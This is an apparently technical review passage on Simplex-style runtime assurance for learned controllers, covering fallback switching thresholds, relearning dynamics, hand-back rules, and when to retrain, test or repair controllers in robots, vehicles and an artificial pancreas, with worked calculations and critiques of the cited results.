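Phan and colleagues tested the design on a simulated rover that drives to a target among 12 round obstacles. Its top speed is 0.8 m/s, it can brake at 1.6 m/s², and it measures the distance to obstacles with 32 sensors. The fallback always starts by braking as hard as it can. The rover travels v²/(2a) metres while braking to a stop from speed v at deceleration a, which is 0.64/3.2 = 0.2 m from top speed.

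The rover also has to stop at least 0.2 m from any obstacle. An obstacle can stick out by up to 0.01 m between the lines of sight of two neighbouring sensors, so the designers add that as well. At top speed the fallback therefore needs

0.2 (stopping) + 0.2 (margin) + 0.01 (sensor allowance) = 0.41 m

of measured clearance. Every tenth of a second, the decision module simulates the next step under the learned controller's proposed acceleration, and it hands over control if the clearance would fall below this threshold. A slower rover needs less room. At 0.4 m/s the threshold is 0.26 m.

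Control returns to the learned controller when the clearance reaches 0.81 m. The extra 0.4 m is the distance the rover covers in five steps at top speed, so the learned controller will keep control for at least another four steps, whatever it does. This gap between the two thresholds is a form of hysteresis, so at a clearance of 0.6 m, whichever controller is in charge stays in charge.

After stopping the rover, the fallback picks a safe heading at random, turns the rover, and drives on until the clearance reaches 0.81 m or it has to brake again. Braking alone would leave the rover parked in front of the obstacle, where the clearance never grows.

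The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs. In those runs it was in control of the rover for an average of 156 steps, or nearly 16 seconds. That is longer than the learned controller's average run on its own, which lasted 139 steps.

### When the brakes get worse

Suppose a slippery surface halves the rover's braking deceleration to 0.8 m/s². The rover then needs 0.64/1.6 = 0.4 m to stop from top speed. The decision module still uses a stopping distance of 0.2 m, so it hands over control too late.

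| Speed (m/s) | Threshold in use (m) | Threshold needed with half the braking (m) | Margin left after the stop (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0 |

The last column should read 0.2 in every row. At top speed, the rover uses up the whole margin and stops just as it touches the obstacle. With a third of the original braking, it would hit the obstacle at about 0.46 m/s.

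A change that makes the learned controller fail can therefore also invalidate the fallback's proof. Even if the two controllers share nothing in their design or training, they can still depend on the same tyres. Other changes, such as a blocked camera that only the learned controller uses, don't affect the fallback.

A designer who expects slippery ground can assume the worst braking from the start. With half the braking, the thresholds at top speed become 0.61 m for the hand-over and 1.01 m for the return. The learned controller may then hardly ever run among closely spaced obstacles, even on good ground.

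This remedy also has a limit, because the rover's sensors detect obstacles only up to 2 m away. If its braking deceleration drops below about 0.18 m/s², the rover can't stop in time from top speed even if it brakes as soon as it detects an obstacle, and the only protection left is to lower its top speed.

### A fallback that relearns the dynamics

Mao, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *SL1-Simplex*, deal with the problem by updating the fallback itself. Their fallback controls a vehicle's speed and limits wheel slip, the difference between the vehicle's speed and the speed at which its wheels are rolling. It responds to changes on three levels:

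- An adaptive controller compares the vehicle's motion with the prediction of a dynamics model and corrects for the difference. This covers small errors.
- The system stores separate dynamics models for surfaces that the designers foresaw, such as dry, wet, snowy and icy roads, and switches between them.
- On a surface that none of these fits, it learns a new dynamics model from the last few seconds of driving and recomputes the controller from it.

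Learning takes seconds because the dynamics model is tiny. It uses four numbers to describe how the speeds of the wheels and the vehicle affect each other, and it also includes the effect of the throttle and brakes. Standard equations then turn the model into a controller without trial and error.

In the test, a simulated one-fifth-scale truck drove from dirt to grass and then onto snow, which it had never driven on. It recorded its speeds 100 times a second, learned a dynamics model from its first two seconds on the snow, and then sped up to about 3.9 m/s. Its wheel slip stayed within the limit throughout. A version without relearning failed on the snow.

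However, the truck had advance warning of the snow, which a driver who meets black ice in a bend doesn't get. Mao and colleagues assume that its sensors correctly identify the surface ahead, and they had it slow from 10 m/s to 1 m/s seven metres before the snow began. It therefore covered about 2 m in the two seconds it spent collecting data, rather than the 20 m it would have covered at 10 m/s. The system doesn't update its commands during that time, because it has no reliable dynamics model to compute new ones from.

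The guarantee on the learned dynamics model is also loose. The model's total error is at most 0.9 with a probability of at least 70%. Two of the four numbers the truck learned on the snow were smaller than 0.9, so they could be badly wrong even when the guarantee holds. The adaptive controller can correct some of the remaining error. Mao and colleagues tested the truck only in a straight line on flat ground, where a mistake in speed is much less likely to cause a skid than in a bend.

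### Checking a backup plan at every step

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to verify the fallback in advance. The decision module instead stores a backup plan, a sequence of commands that keeps the machine safe indefinitely if the machine follows it and then repeats the last command. The plan might end with a car parked at the roadside. At each step:

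1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller builds a plan that starts with this command and then brings the machine to safety.
3. The decision module simulates the plan, or computes every state it could lead to if there are disturbances.
4. If the plan is safe throughout, it replaces the stored plan. If it is unsafe, or if the check takes too long, the stored plan remains.
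5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the module deletes that command from the plan.

Suppose the rover is moving at top speed with 0.6 m of clearance, and the learned controller commands the rover to keep going. Driving on for one step (0.08 m) and then braking (0.2 m) would leave 0.32 m, which is more than the required 0.21 m, so the module accepts this plan. At 0.45 m of clearance, the same plan would leave only 0.17 m, so the module rejects it and the rover starts braking, following the plan stored one step earlier.

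The proof resembles the one for the original Simplex. The machine starts with a safe plan, and the module replaces it only with another safe plan. Neither controller has to be correct, so both can be neural networks. Control returns to the learned controller automatically as soon as one of its commands fits into a safe plan. In a simulation of 15 F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, neural networks without the plan check caused a collision. With the check, the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart and flew a pattern that looked like a roundabout.

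Some assumptions remain:

- The machine has to start with a safe plan.
- The decision module has to check plans correctly. A module that rejects every new plan also counts as correct, so the theorem doesn't promise that the learned controller will ever run.
- The dynamics model used for the check has to be accurate.

The last of these is the same assumption that failed for the rover. If the rover's real braking is half the value the module uses, the module still accepts the plan to drive on at a clearance of 0.5 m, because it predicts that 0.22 m will remain after the stop. The rover would actually stop with 0.02 m left. Mehmood and colleagues don't consider the assumption very burdensome, because conventional control theory needs an accurate model too. That is a fair comparison between methods, but it doesn't help a system whose dynamics have just changed.

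Checking plans during operation makes recovery easier because the system can use newly learned dynamics in the next check, without recomputing a recoverable region. A system could relearn the dynamics as SL1-Simplex does and check each plan against the result. Neither paper tests this combination, and it could still leave the machine with an unsafe plan when the dynamics change, because the stored plan was checked only against the old dynamics. To prevent this, the module would have to check every plan against a range of possible dynamics, including slippery ones, before the road freezes.

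### Handing control back

In the original Simplex, a learned controller that had proposed an unrecoverable action stayed off until a person turned it back on. That is sensible when engineers are testing a new controller and want to know what went wrong, but it is impractical in a car, where an engineer would have to turn the controller back on each time.

An automatic return needs a stricter condition than the hand-over, or control would pass back and forth at the edge of the recoverable region. The rover's return threshold depends on distance. For an artificial pancreas, Phan and colleagues returned control only if a simulation showed that the learned controller would not trigger another hand-over within ten time units. The choice of rule affects how much work the learned controller gets done, but they point out that it doesn't affect safety, because the decision module keeps checking every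 action after the return.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used two thresholds on a real pendulum that a motor balances upright. They combine the pendulum's angles and speeds into an instability index, which is 0 at the balance point and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the neural network when it drops below 0.1. The index grows with the square of the distance from the balance point, so 0.1 is about a third of the way to the edge. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the fallback took over, steadied it, and returned control to the network.

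The neural network and the fallback ran in isolated parts of the same computer, so a software crash or cyberattack on the network's side would leave the fallback working. The monitor could also take over if the network's output arrived late. This was worthwhile because the slowest response in 10,000 samples took 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond cycle.

The design has two weak points. First, to save computing time, Nesti and colleagues check the present state instead of predicting the next one, so a single bad command near the edge could in principle push the pendulum too far. They report that this never happened in their experiments, and they believe the true region is much larger than their estimate. Second, they tested the region's edge in simulation with the machine's parameters changed by only 5%. The fallback always recovered, but these tests don't cover a change as large as halving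 the braking.

### Returning control after a look ahead

In traffic, the current state may not be enough to tell whether it is wise to switch back to the trained controller. A car may have a clear road now but a busy junction 200 metres ahead. *Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses different methods for switching to the safe controller and for switching back.

The hand-over has to be quick. A small neural network predicts each controller's average speed and probability of collision in the current conditions, and the system picks the controller with the better score. The network was trained on 164 hours of simulated driving with varied weather, traffic and camera faults.

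The system can take longer to decide when to switch back, because the fallback is already driving. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. Each simulated future covers the next three stretches of road, with random changes in weather and traffic and random sensor failures. The score penalizes repeated switching. The search took 0.38 seconds with 100 simulated futures and 1.64 seconds with 1,000, but using only 100 led to more switches and slightly less safe driving.

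The car also never returns control to the learned controller at junctions, in roundabouts or during lane changes. Before taking over again, the learned controller runs in shadow mode until it has caught up with the current situation.

Luo and colleagues compared five arrangements in the driving simulator CARLA, with 30 runs on each of four tracks. The one-way Simplex never returned control. The "short-sighted" version returned it whenever the learned driver had the better immediate score. These are the median travel times in seconds without injected camera faults:

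| Track | Learned driver only | Fallback only | One-way Simplex | Short-sighted return | Look-ahead return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | No run finished | 253 | 251 | 129 | 152 |
| Suburb | 92 | No run finished | No run finished | 108 | 111 |
| Freeway | 291 | 607 | 565 | 427 | 362 |
| Tunnel and city | 85 | 186 | 146 | 117 | 106 |

On the three tracks that the one-way Simplex could finish, the version that looks ahead before returning control took 27% to 39% less time than the one-way Simplex. The short-sighted version was about as fast overall, so speed alone doesn't justify the look-ahead search.

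The difference in reliability is more persuasive. Without camera faults, the short-sighted version failed to finish 3 of its 120 runs and the look-ahead version failed to finish 1. When Luo and colleagues permanently blocked the car's centre camera partway through the drive, the short-sighted version failed 33 times and the look-ahead version 6 times. With temporary blockages, the figures were 21 and 3. In the runs without camera faults, the look-ahead version also returned control less often, averaging between 0.7 and 3 times per run, compared with 1.5 to 4.7 for the short-sighted version.

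The fallback, CARLA's built-in autopilot, failed all 30 runs on the suburban track when it drove alone, while the learned driver, supposedly the riskier controller, finished 29 of 30. The one-way Simplex also failed all 30, because it could not switch back once it had switched to the autopilot. Luo and colleagues call the one-way version the safest of the three Simplex designs, but their results for this track contradict that.

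They acknowledge that nobody can formally verify their method. It depends on learned predictions of collisions, which came from the same simulator and the same 50 stretches of road as the tests. The results are good evidence for looking ahead where the system has plenty of data about both controllers, but they provide little evidence about road surfaces that the data don't cover.

*A Universal Policy Wrapper with Guarantees* (2025) presents a wrapper that combines any policy trained by reinforcement learning with a fallback policy known to reach the goal. The wrapper uses the learned policy's value function, which estimates future rewards, to determine when the fallback should override the learned policy. The paper proves that the combined system inherits the fallback's ability to reach the goal. The wrapper needs no additional knowledge of the dynamics.

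Reaching the goal is closer to stability than to safety. The proof also gives the wrapper only the guarantees that the fallback already has. If a damaged motor keeps the fallback from reaching the goal, the proof no longer guarantees that the wrapper will reach it.

### The cost of a long stay

A fallback that keeps control for too long can cancel the benefit of a learned controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) studied a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 m of a planned path along a pavement. Its learned controller can drive at up to 1 m/s. The fallback steers towards a point 1 m ahead on the path and is limited to 0.5 m/s.

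To find the recoverable region, they ran the fallback in about 1.2 million simulations, starting from 11,907 states on each of 100 random paths. From the states they accepted, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 m from the path and took at most 12.45 seconds to settle. They therefore set 12.45 seconds as the minimum time the fallback stays in control. After every switch to the fallback, the robot drives at no more than half its top speed for at least that long, even if it is back on the path after two seconds.

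They tested the robot on a simulated course with sharp corners and straights of 7.5 to 10 m.

| Controller | Average speed (m/s) | Largest distance from the path (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller only | 0.730 | 1.375 |
| Fallback only | 0.490 | 0.539 |
| Simplex with both | 0.492 | 0.708 |
| A standard path-following controller | 0.949 | 0.734 |

Simplex achieved its main purpose of keeping the system within the 1 m limit, which the learned controller exceeded when used alone. But the combination of the learned controller and the fallback was no faster than the fallback alone, and it strayed further from the path. In 12.45 seconds the fallback covers about 6 m, which is most of a straight, so the learned controller probably had little time in control before the next corner. On a smoothly curved course, where the fallback was hardly needed, the combination was 9% faster than the fallback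 alone.

The last row casts some doubt on the whole design, because a conventional controller with no learned part was nearly twice as fast and also stayed within the limit. That controller had no verified fallback, but the comparison suggests that a better fallback could have helped this robot more than a better switching rule.

The estimate of the recoverable region was also too optimistic. When Jäger and colleagues used a deliberately undertrained controller, the robot strayed up to 0.936 m from the path, beyond the predicted 0.681 m. They attribute this to the sharp corners, which the simulated paths had not included. The robot stayed within the limit only because the limit happened to be large enough to cover the error.

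Returning control as soon as the robot is back on the path, as Nesti and colleagues do with their pendulum, would probably shorten its time in the fallback considerably. Jäger and colleagues suggest an average dwell time instead of the fixed minimum, though it would require closer monitoring. They also suggest several fallbacks for different situations. Choosing among them would be another switching problem, and the system would have less time to solve it.

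### When no state is safe

The rover can stop and wait indefinitely, but some machines can't do so safely. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of fixed-wing aircraft could fall back on flying in non-intersecting circles to give people time to intervene. In their proof, they treat such a plan as safe forever, but an aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs low.

The artificial pancreas has a similar problem. It delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes and should keep their blood glucose between 4 and 11 mmol/L. Too much insulin can push glucose dangerously low, and the device cannot remove insulin, so the most the fallback can do is switch off the pump. Phan and colleagues define the recoverable region by the lower limit alone, so a state is recoverable if glucose will not fall below 4 mmol/L with the pump off.

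That definition suits a short interruption. In a longer one, the fallback protects the patient from an overdose, but without insulin their glucose keeps rising, which can become dangerous within hours. The proof still holds during that time because it covers only the lower limit.

For machines like these, the library entry for the fallback should include a time limit as well as a recoverable region. Designers can compare that limit with the time the system needs to find or train a replacement. If training takes a day and the pump can safely stay off for two hours, the system needs another fallback for the remaining 22 hours, such as manual injections by the patient or a fixed low dose set by a doctor.

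## Retraining and admitting a replacement

If no stored controller works, the system can train a new one while the fallback runs. Training takes time and money, and the change in conditions may end before the new controller is ready, so the system first has to decide whether to train.

### When retraining pays

Suppose that the fallback loses 10 units an hour compared with normal operation and a new controller would lose 2. Training takes 5 hours and costs 40. If the change lasts T hours, staying with the fallback costs 10T. Retraining costs 40 for the training, 50 for five hours under the fallback, and 2 for each hour after that:

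40 + 50 + 2(T − 5) = 80 + 2T

This is less than 10T only if the change lasts more than 10 hours. In general, retraining pays if

T > training time + training cost / (fallback's hourly loss − new controller's hourly loss)

If only half of all training attempts produce a usable controller, the expected saving halves, and the change has to last more than 15 hours for retraining to be worthwhile. Retraining is more attractive when changes recur. Retraining for a single six-hour storm loses 32 units, but the stored controller saves 48 in the next such storm if the system recognizes it at once.

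The length of a change is usually unknown. Suppose that half of all changes last one hour and half last 30 hours. Starting training immediately saves 60 units on average, while waiting an hour and training only if the change persists saves 76. If the system can stop training when conditions return to normal, and only the hours used count against the savings, starting immediately also saves 76.

The benefit of retraining is uncertain too. *Towards a Framework for Adapting Machine Learning Components* (Casimiro, Romano and colleagues, 2022) divides it into two estimates: how much retraining would improve the learned component, and how much that improvement would help the whole system. The second estimate depends on the situation. The group's early example was a scheduler that sends computing jobs to one of two types of machine. If both types run a job about equally fast, a wrong choice adds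 little delay, so a more accurate scheduler would help the system little.

For the first estimate, the early version used a simple formula:

gain in accuracy = (100 − present accuracy) × amount of new data × impact factor

If a component is 95% accurate, retraining it on six units of new data with an impact factor of 0.1 should add 3 percentage points. The formula is only a rough guide, since it gives 100% accuracy for ten units of data. The framework also assigns a cost and a delay to both retraining and carrying on. A probabilistic model checker, a program that works through possible sequences of decisions and chance events, then finds the strategy with the highest expected value.

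In *Self-adapting Machine Learning-based Systems via a Probabilistic Model Checking Framework*, Casimiro, Soares and colleagues (2024) tested the approach on a fraud-detection system with real, publicly available data. The approach's retraining decisions came significantly closer to the optimum than retraining at fixed intervals or in reaction to problems. The researchers first assumed that the fraud detector's current accuracy is always available to the system. They then used estimates instead, because banks often can't tell straight away which payments were fraudulent.

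A change alarm alone is a poor reason to retrain when training is expensive. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) gives the example of a system that predicts house prices. If prices have changed for studio flats but not for mansions, retraining may not improve the answers enough to cover its cost, particularly if most users ask about mansions. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues found in *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) that methods that retrain after every detected change work well when retraining is cheap but retrain far too often when it is expensive.

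Regol and colleagues also prove a limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile. Over T periods, the best schedule retrains at most

T − √(α/L)

times. Here α is the cost of retraining, measured in units of what it would cost to get every prediction in one period wrong, and L is the most that one period of newer data can change the error rate. With 12 months, α = 1 and L = 0.02, the limit is 4.9, so at most four retrainings.

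A direct calculation shows that the limit is loose. Retraining in month 6 replaces a classifier that is six months older, so it lowers the error rate by at most 12 percentage points in each of the seven remaining months. That saves at most 0.84, which is less than the cost of 1. No other month saves more, so in this example the system should never retrain.

Regol and colleagues decide case by case whether to retrain by forecasting the error rates of the current classifier and of classifiers not yet trained. They use simple methods such as linear regression because a company typically has only 10 to 20 past versions to learn from. Cash App's *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*, a summary for engineers, explains that the system then retrains if a chosen percentile of the predicted cost is lower with retraining than without it. The method outperformed the competing methods on seven datasets,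 two of them synthetic.

All of these tests used classifiers with a history of earlier versions. A robot in its first winter has no such history, and the hourly loss of a controller not yet trained is the hardest number in the formula to estimate. A sensible system would start with a pessimistic guess and revise it as training progresses.

### Collecting data under a fallback

A cautious fallback provides poor training data because it avoids many of the states the new controller will have to handle. Suppose a fallback never drives the rover from the Simplex experiments faster than 0.4 m/s, and the recorded stopping distances are 0.0125 m from 0.2 m/s and 0.05 m from 0.4 m/s. A dynamics model that extrapolates linearly from these distances predicts 0.125 m from 0.8 m/s. The real distance is 0.2 m, so a controller trained in that model would brake too late.

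| Source of training data | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The fallback's actions | Real examples of safe behaviour | The new controller copies the fallback's caution and learns nothing about other actions |
| Shadow mode with a simulator | The new controller's own proposals, with simulated results | The simulator may still use the old dynamics |
| Supplied data or a ready-made dynamics model | Experience of the new conditions from the start | Someone has to have foreseen those conditions |

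REPTILE relied on supplied data for its summer controller. Supplied data is the quickest source where it exists, but a system needs one of the other sources when the change is unexpected.

Learning from the fallback's actions can fail badly, as Phan and colleagues found with a simulated pendulum that a network had to balance upright. They compared two ways to handle a proposed action that would have taken the pendulum out of the recoverable region:

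- One version replaced the action with the fallback's, trained the network on the replacement, and let the attempt continue.
- The other trained the network on its own rejected action, with a large penalty, and used the fallback only to end the attempt safely.

Each network trained for a million steps and was then tested from the same 1,000 starting states. The network trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, after about 15 steps on average. The network trained with penalties never did so in 500 steps. Two learning algorithms gave the same result, and replacing the rejected actions with random safe ones worked no better.

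The likely reason is that the first network never received a low score for its own dangerous proposals. In a complete Simplex system, the fallback would have blocked those proposals, causing hand-overs instead of falls, but a controller that has to hand over every 15 steps is of little use.

Phan and colleagues use shadow mode in their Neural Simplex Architecture. The fallback controls the real machine while the network proposes an action at every step, and a simulator calculates the state that action would lead to one step later. The system stores the current state, the proposed action, the simulated next state and the reward as a training sample. Because the machine never carries out the proposed actions, the system can add random noise to them to try a wider range.

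Shadow mode samples many actions but a limited range of states, because every simulation starts from the machine's current state. Phan and colleagues reduce this problem by also collecting samples while the network is in control.

The simulator is the bigger weakness after the dynamics change. If ice halves the rover's braking and the simulator still uses the old value, retraining teaches the network that 0.5 m of clearance at top speed is safe, although the rover now needs 0.61 m. Phan and colleagues leave this kind of mismatch between model and machine to future work. Until the system corrects its simulator with real data, shadow-mode retraining can make a controller worse.

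### Which old data to keep

Real data from the new conditions are scarce at first, so it helps to keep whatever is still valid from before. For example, ice changes how a car brakes but not where the road bends. In *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes*, Maity, Modak and Toso (2026) choose separately for each state and action how far back to look when estimating the reward and next-state probabilities.

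The method starts with data from the present period, adds earlier periods one at a time, and calculates a confidence interval after each addition. It looks back as far as it can while all the intervals still have a value in common. Suppose that the intervals for one reward are as follows:

| Data included | Confidence interval | Values common to all intervals so far |
|---|---|---|
| Present period | 0.10 to 0.70 | 0.10 to 0.70 |
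| One earlier period added | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.60 |
| Two earlier periods added | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.60 |
| Three earlier periods added | 0.62 to 0.72 | None |

The method uses two earlier periods and estimates the reward as 0.525, the middle of the last common range. It leaves out the third period, which probably dates from before a change. For a reward that has never changed, the method could use the whole history.

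If at most a fraction ε of the rewards and transition probabilities changes between periods, the theory requires about 1/ε past periods, or 20 if ε is 5%. With H observations in each period, the long-run loss compared with the best policy is then at most proportional to √(ε/H), ignoring logarithmic factors. This result holds only if ε times the number of states is at most 2, so it covers environments with up to 40 states when ε is 5%.

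Maity and colleagues also assume that the system knows when each period begins and that every action has some chance of being taken in every state. A fallback that always brakes near an obstacle violates the second assumption. If the car uses this fallback on ice, it collects no data on what happens there when it doesn't brake near an obstacle, and no method of selecting old data can replace those observations.

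### Retraining the rover and the artificial pancreas

In their rover experiment, Phan and colleagues updated the network once for every step that the fallback was in control, or about 71,000 times over 10,000 runs. At 0.1 seconds a step, that is about two hours of fallback control in roughly 40 hours of simulated driving. They then tested four versions of the network without the fallback, from the same 1,000 starting states.

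| Result of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unsafe proposal | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Runs that ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Average total reward | −9,137 | −9,969 | −5,315 | −684 |

After 20,000 updates, the network made fewer unsafe proposals than before retraining, but its average reward was lower, probably because of the extra timeouts. A rover loses 20,000 points for an unsafe proposal, but 50,500 for spending all 500 steps 5 m from its target. If the system had stopped training then and checked only safety, it would have admitted a network that got stuck more often.

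Continuing the original training was much less effective, even with 3 million more samples. Phan and colleagues attribute retraining's advantage to practice in the states that the rover actually visits. The comparison somewhat overstates retraining's efficiency, because 71,000 is the number of updates rather than samples. The system also stored samples from every step in which the network was driving, so retraining drew on far more than 71,000 new samples.

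For the artificial pancreas, Phan and colleagues deliberately stopped the original training early. Of the first 400 runs, 250 led to a hand-over, and none of the remaining 9,600 did. In a separate test from 1,000 starting states, the number of runs that reached an unrecoverable state fell from 1,000 to 0, and the average total reward nearly tripled. It is unclear how much retraining this took, because they report 61 updates, although 250 hand-overs should have led to at least 250.

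The environment stayed the same in both experiments; the rover's 12 obstacles, for example, stood in the same places during the original training, retraining and tests. The results are good evidence that a system can repair an undertrained controller while a fallback protects the machine. They don't show that it can adapt a well-trained controller to new dynamics, which is harder because the simulator and the fallback may be wrong as well.

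*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) combines the same retraining module with a new switching test, and applies them to a neural network that controls voltage in a small local power grid. The test uses a barrier certificate, a function h of the state that is negative in every unsafe state and can't fall below zero while the fallback is in control. The fallback takes over if the predicted value of h after the next step, minus the largest possible prediction error, is zero or less. It also takes over if the state is close to the edge of its permitted range.

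For example, suppose h is 0.30 and the network's action would lower it by 2 per second. After a step of 0.1 seconds, h would be 0.10, or at least 0.05 allowing for an error of up to 0.05, so the network may act. If the action would lower h by 2.6 per second, h could fall below zero, so the fallback acts instead. In the Neural Simplex design, the test that triggers the hand-over also determines which training samples receive a penalty. A bad update can therefore waste time but can't endanger the grid, as long as the dynamics model behind the certificate is accurate.

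### Testing a new controller before it takes over

A high reward at the end of training is weak evidence that a controller is ready, because it comes from the conditions and simulator used in training. Admission tests should use separate runs in the new conditions, including states where the old controller failed, and check several measures. The rover's results after 20,000 updates show why one measure is not enough.

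If the new controller replaces the old one, it must also pass tests in the old conditions, because it has to do everything that the old one did. A controller that joins a library may be useless on dry roads, provided that the switching rule never selects it there. Testing it in the old conditions is still useful, because the tests show which limits to record in its library entry.

The number of test runs limits how low a failure rate a test without failures can demonstrate. A controller must complete about 3/p independent runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails in less than a fraction p of runs. The retrained pancreas controller's 1,000 clean runs therefore support a failure rate below 0.3% for starting states like those in the test. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about 3 million clean runs, which is usually possible only in simulation.

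Any test becomes less reliable the more often the system can retry it. If an unsuitable controller has a 5% chance of passing and the system trains ten of them in a row, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A procedure like REPTILE's, which retrains as often as necessary, should use fresh test cases for each candidate and a stricter standard after each failure.

When there is no time for many trials, a system can base admission on a prediction, such as the lower bound that Nguyen and Huynh calculate for a repaired policy's return. If the predicted return has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the bound is

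μ − σ√((1 − α)/α)

where α is the accepted chance that the real return is lower than the bound. With a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 10 and α = 5%, the bound is 56. With α = 10%, it is 70. If the required minimum is 60, the system would use the fallback in the first case and the repaired policy in the second.

Multiplying each motor command by E[G]/E[G²], where G is the fraction of the motor's strength that remains, can compensate for a weak motor without retraining. If the motor is known to be at half strength, the factor is 2. If it is equally likely to be at half or full strength, the factor is 0.75/0.625, or 1.2. This correction takes a moment to calculate, so it is worth trying before hours of retraining, but it can't help when the machine needs a different way of moving.

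### Repairing failures without breaking past successes

Retraining a network to fix one failure can cause another, because the same weights determine its behaviour in every situation. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a care robot that reaches a patient's bed in time from every room except the kitchen. A repair that gets the robot there in time from the kitchen might make it late from the living room.

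Their method divides the possible starting states into small regions and sorts these into three groups:

- In verified regions, a program has proved that the controller succeeds from every starting state. The method protects these regions.
- In failing regions, at least one of 100 sampled starting states leads to failure. The method tries to repair these.
- In the remaining regions, all 100 samples succeed but the program could not find a proof. The method doesn't initially protect these regions.

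The repair makes small random changes to the network's weights. It keeps changes that improve the results and sometimes keeps ones that make them slightly worse, which helps it escape local optima. It rejects any change that causes a sampled run from a protected region to fail.

The method also discourages changes that bring a protected run close to failure. For each run, it calculates a margin, which is positive if the run succeeds. For an underwater vehicle that must stay between two boundaries, the margin is its smallest distance from either one. The method maximizes the average margin in the region under repair plus the average logarithm of the margins in protected regions. The logarithm is 0 for a margin of 1, −2.3 for 0.1 and −4.6 for 0.01, so the penalty grows steeply near failure.

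When all of a region's samples succeed, the method protects that region too and moves on to the next. At the end, it runs the proof program again on every region.

Lu and colleagues tested this on the underwater vehicle, which had to keep its distance from a pipe within a certain range for 30 seconds, and on a simulated car that had to climb out of a valley.

| | Underwater vehicle | Valley car |
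|---|---|---|
| Regions: verified / no failure found / failing | 141 / 963 / 896 | 366 / 11 / 523 |
| The same after the protected repair | 173 / 1,661 / 166 | 469 / 21 / 410 |
| Failing regions repaired | 730 (81.4%) | 123 (23.5%) |
| Verified regions lost | 0 | 0 |
| Failing regions repaired without protection | 730 (81.4%) | 189 (36.1%) |
| Verified regions lost without protection | 9 | 29 |

Protecting verified regions had no downside in the first test. In the second, it prevented the loss of 29 verified regions, but the method repaired 66 fewer failing ones. An ordinary gradient method, which follows the direction of steepest improvement, found no acceptable repair in either test.

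The guarantee covers only verified regions. For the valley car, the method repaired 123 of the 523 failing regions, which should have left 400, but 410 were failing afterwards. No verified region was lost, so the extra ten must come from the 11 regions where the program had found neither a failure nor a proof, and the repair evidently broke them. Lu and colleagues write that their repair introduces no new erroneous behaviour, but this is true only of the regions they had verified.

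The repaired regions are also less certain than the verified ones. For the underwater vehicle, the number of verified regions rose by only 32, so most of the 730 repairs are supported by just 100 successful samples each. A hundred independent successes would support a failure rate below about 3%, but these samples are weaker evidence because the method used them both to choose the repair and to check it.

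The proofs take about 233 seconds of computing time per region. Each round of checks covers the vehicle's 2,000 regions and takes around 130 hours on a single processor core, although many cores can share the work. A fallback with a short time limit may not last until the proofs are complete.

Each proof also holds only for the dynamics it assumes, so a repaired controller that will run on both dry and icy roads needs a separate proof for each.

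### Adding recoveries without changing old behaviour

Another approach is to freeze the old controller's weights and add a new skill for the situations in which it fails. Lu and colleagues considered a separate policy for each region but rejected it because of the memory and delay involved. Even with frozen weights, the system can still fail where it used to succeed, because the rule that activates the new skill may trigger it in a situation that the old controller handled well.

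Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation*, deal with this problem for simulated humanoid robots that have to complete a movement despite a push. Each update has four steps:

1. The system increases the strength of a push until the robot fails.
2. It searches for a correction, lasting about 0.4 seconds, that lets the robot recover.
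3. It learns an entry rule that activates the correction in the recorded recoveries and rejects every state in the protected successful runs.
4. It tests the complete controller. The controller must recover from the chosen pushes without being told when they occur, and must reproduce every protected run exactly. Otherwise the system discards the update.

The proof behind step 3 assumes that a protected run starts from the same state as before and that the simulator has no randomness. The new skill stays inactive in the first state, so the old controller takes the same action as before and the robot reaches the same second state. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the whole run is identical.

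The researchers made two updates for each of two movements on each of two robots, and tested each update with 48 pushes not used in training.

| Recoveries from 48 pushes | Original controller | After two protected updates | Same skills without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First robot, movement A | 5 | 33 | 46 |
| First robot, movement B | 22 | 38 | 42 |
| Second robot, movement A | 20 | 33 | 35 |
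| Second robot, movement B | 13 | 18 | 21 |
| Total out of 192 | 60 | 122 | 144 |

The protected updates added 62 recoveries and lost none of the original controller's successes. Without protection, the same skills recovered from 33 pushes that the protected version failed on, but failed on 11 that the protected version handled. The unprotected skills also changed 46 of 83 protected runs. The robot no longer completed its movement in eight of these runs and completed it differently in the other 38.

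Whether protection is worth losing 22 recoveries depends on what else relies on the old behaviour. If engineers have already checked the rest of the robot against the recorded runs, exact reproduction saves them from repeating those checks. If they care only about whether the robot stays upright, the unprotected version is better on this test. Li and colleagues also tried protecting only the runs that the new skills would otherwise have changed, but this regained none of the lost performance. They think a rule that chooses better among the skills would help more than weaker protection.

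The guarantee is exact, but it covers only recorded runs in a simulator without randomness, and a real robot never repeats a run exactly. The test pushes were small variations on those used in training. On 12 other pushes, which had come up during development, the updated controller gained two recoveries and lost one.

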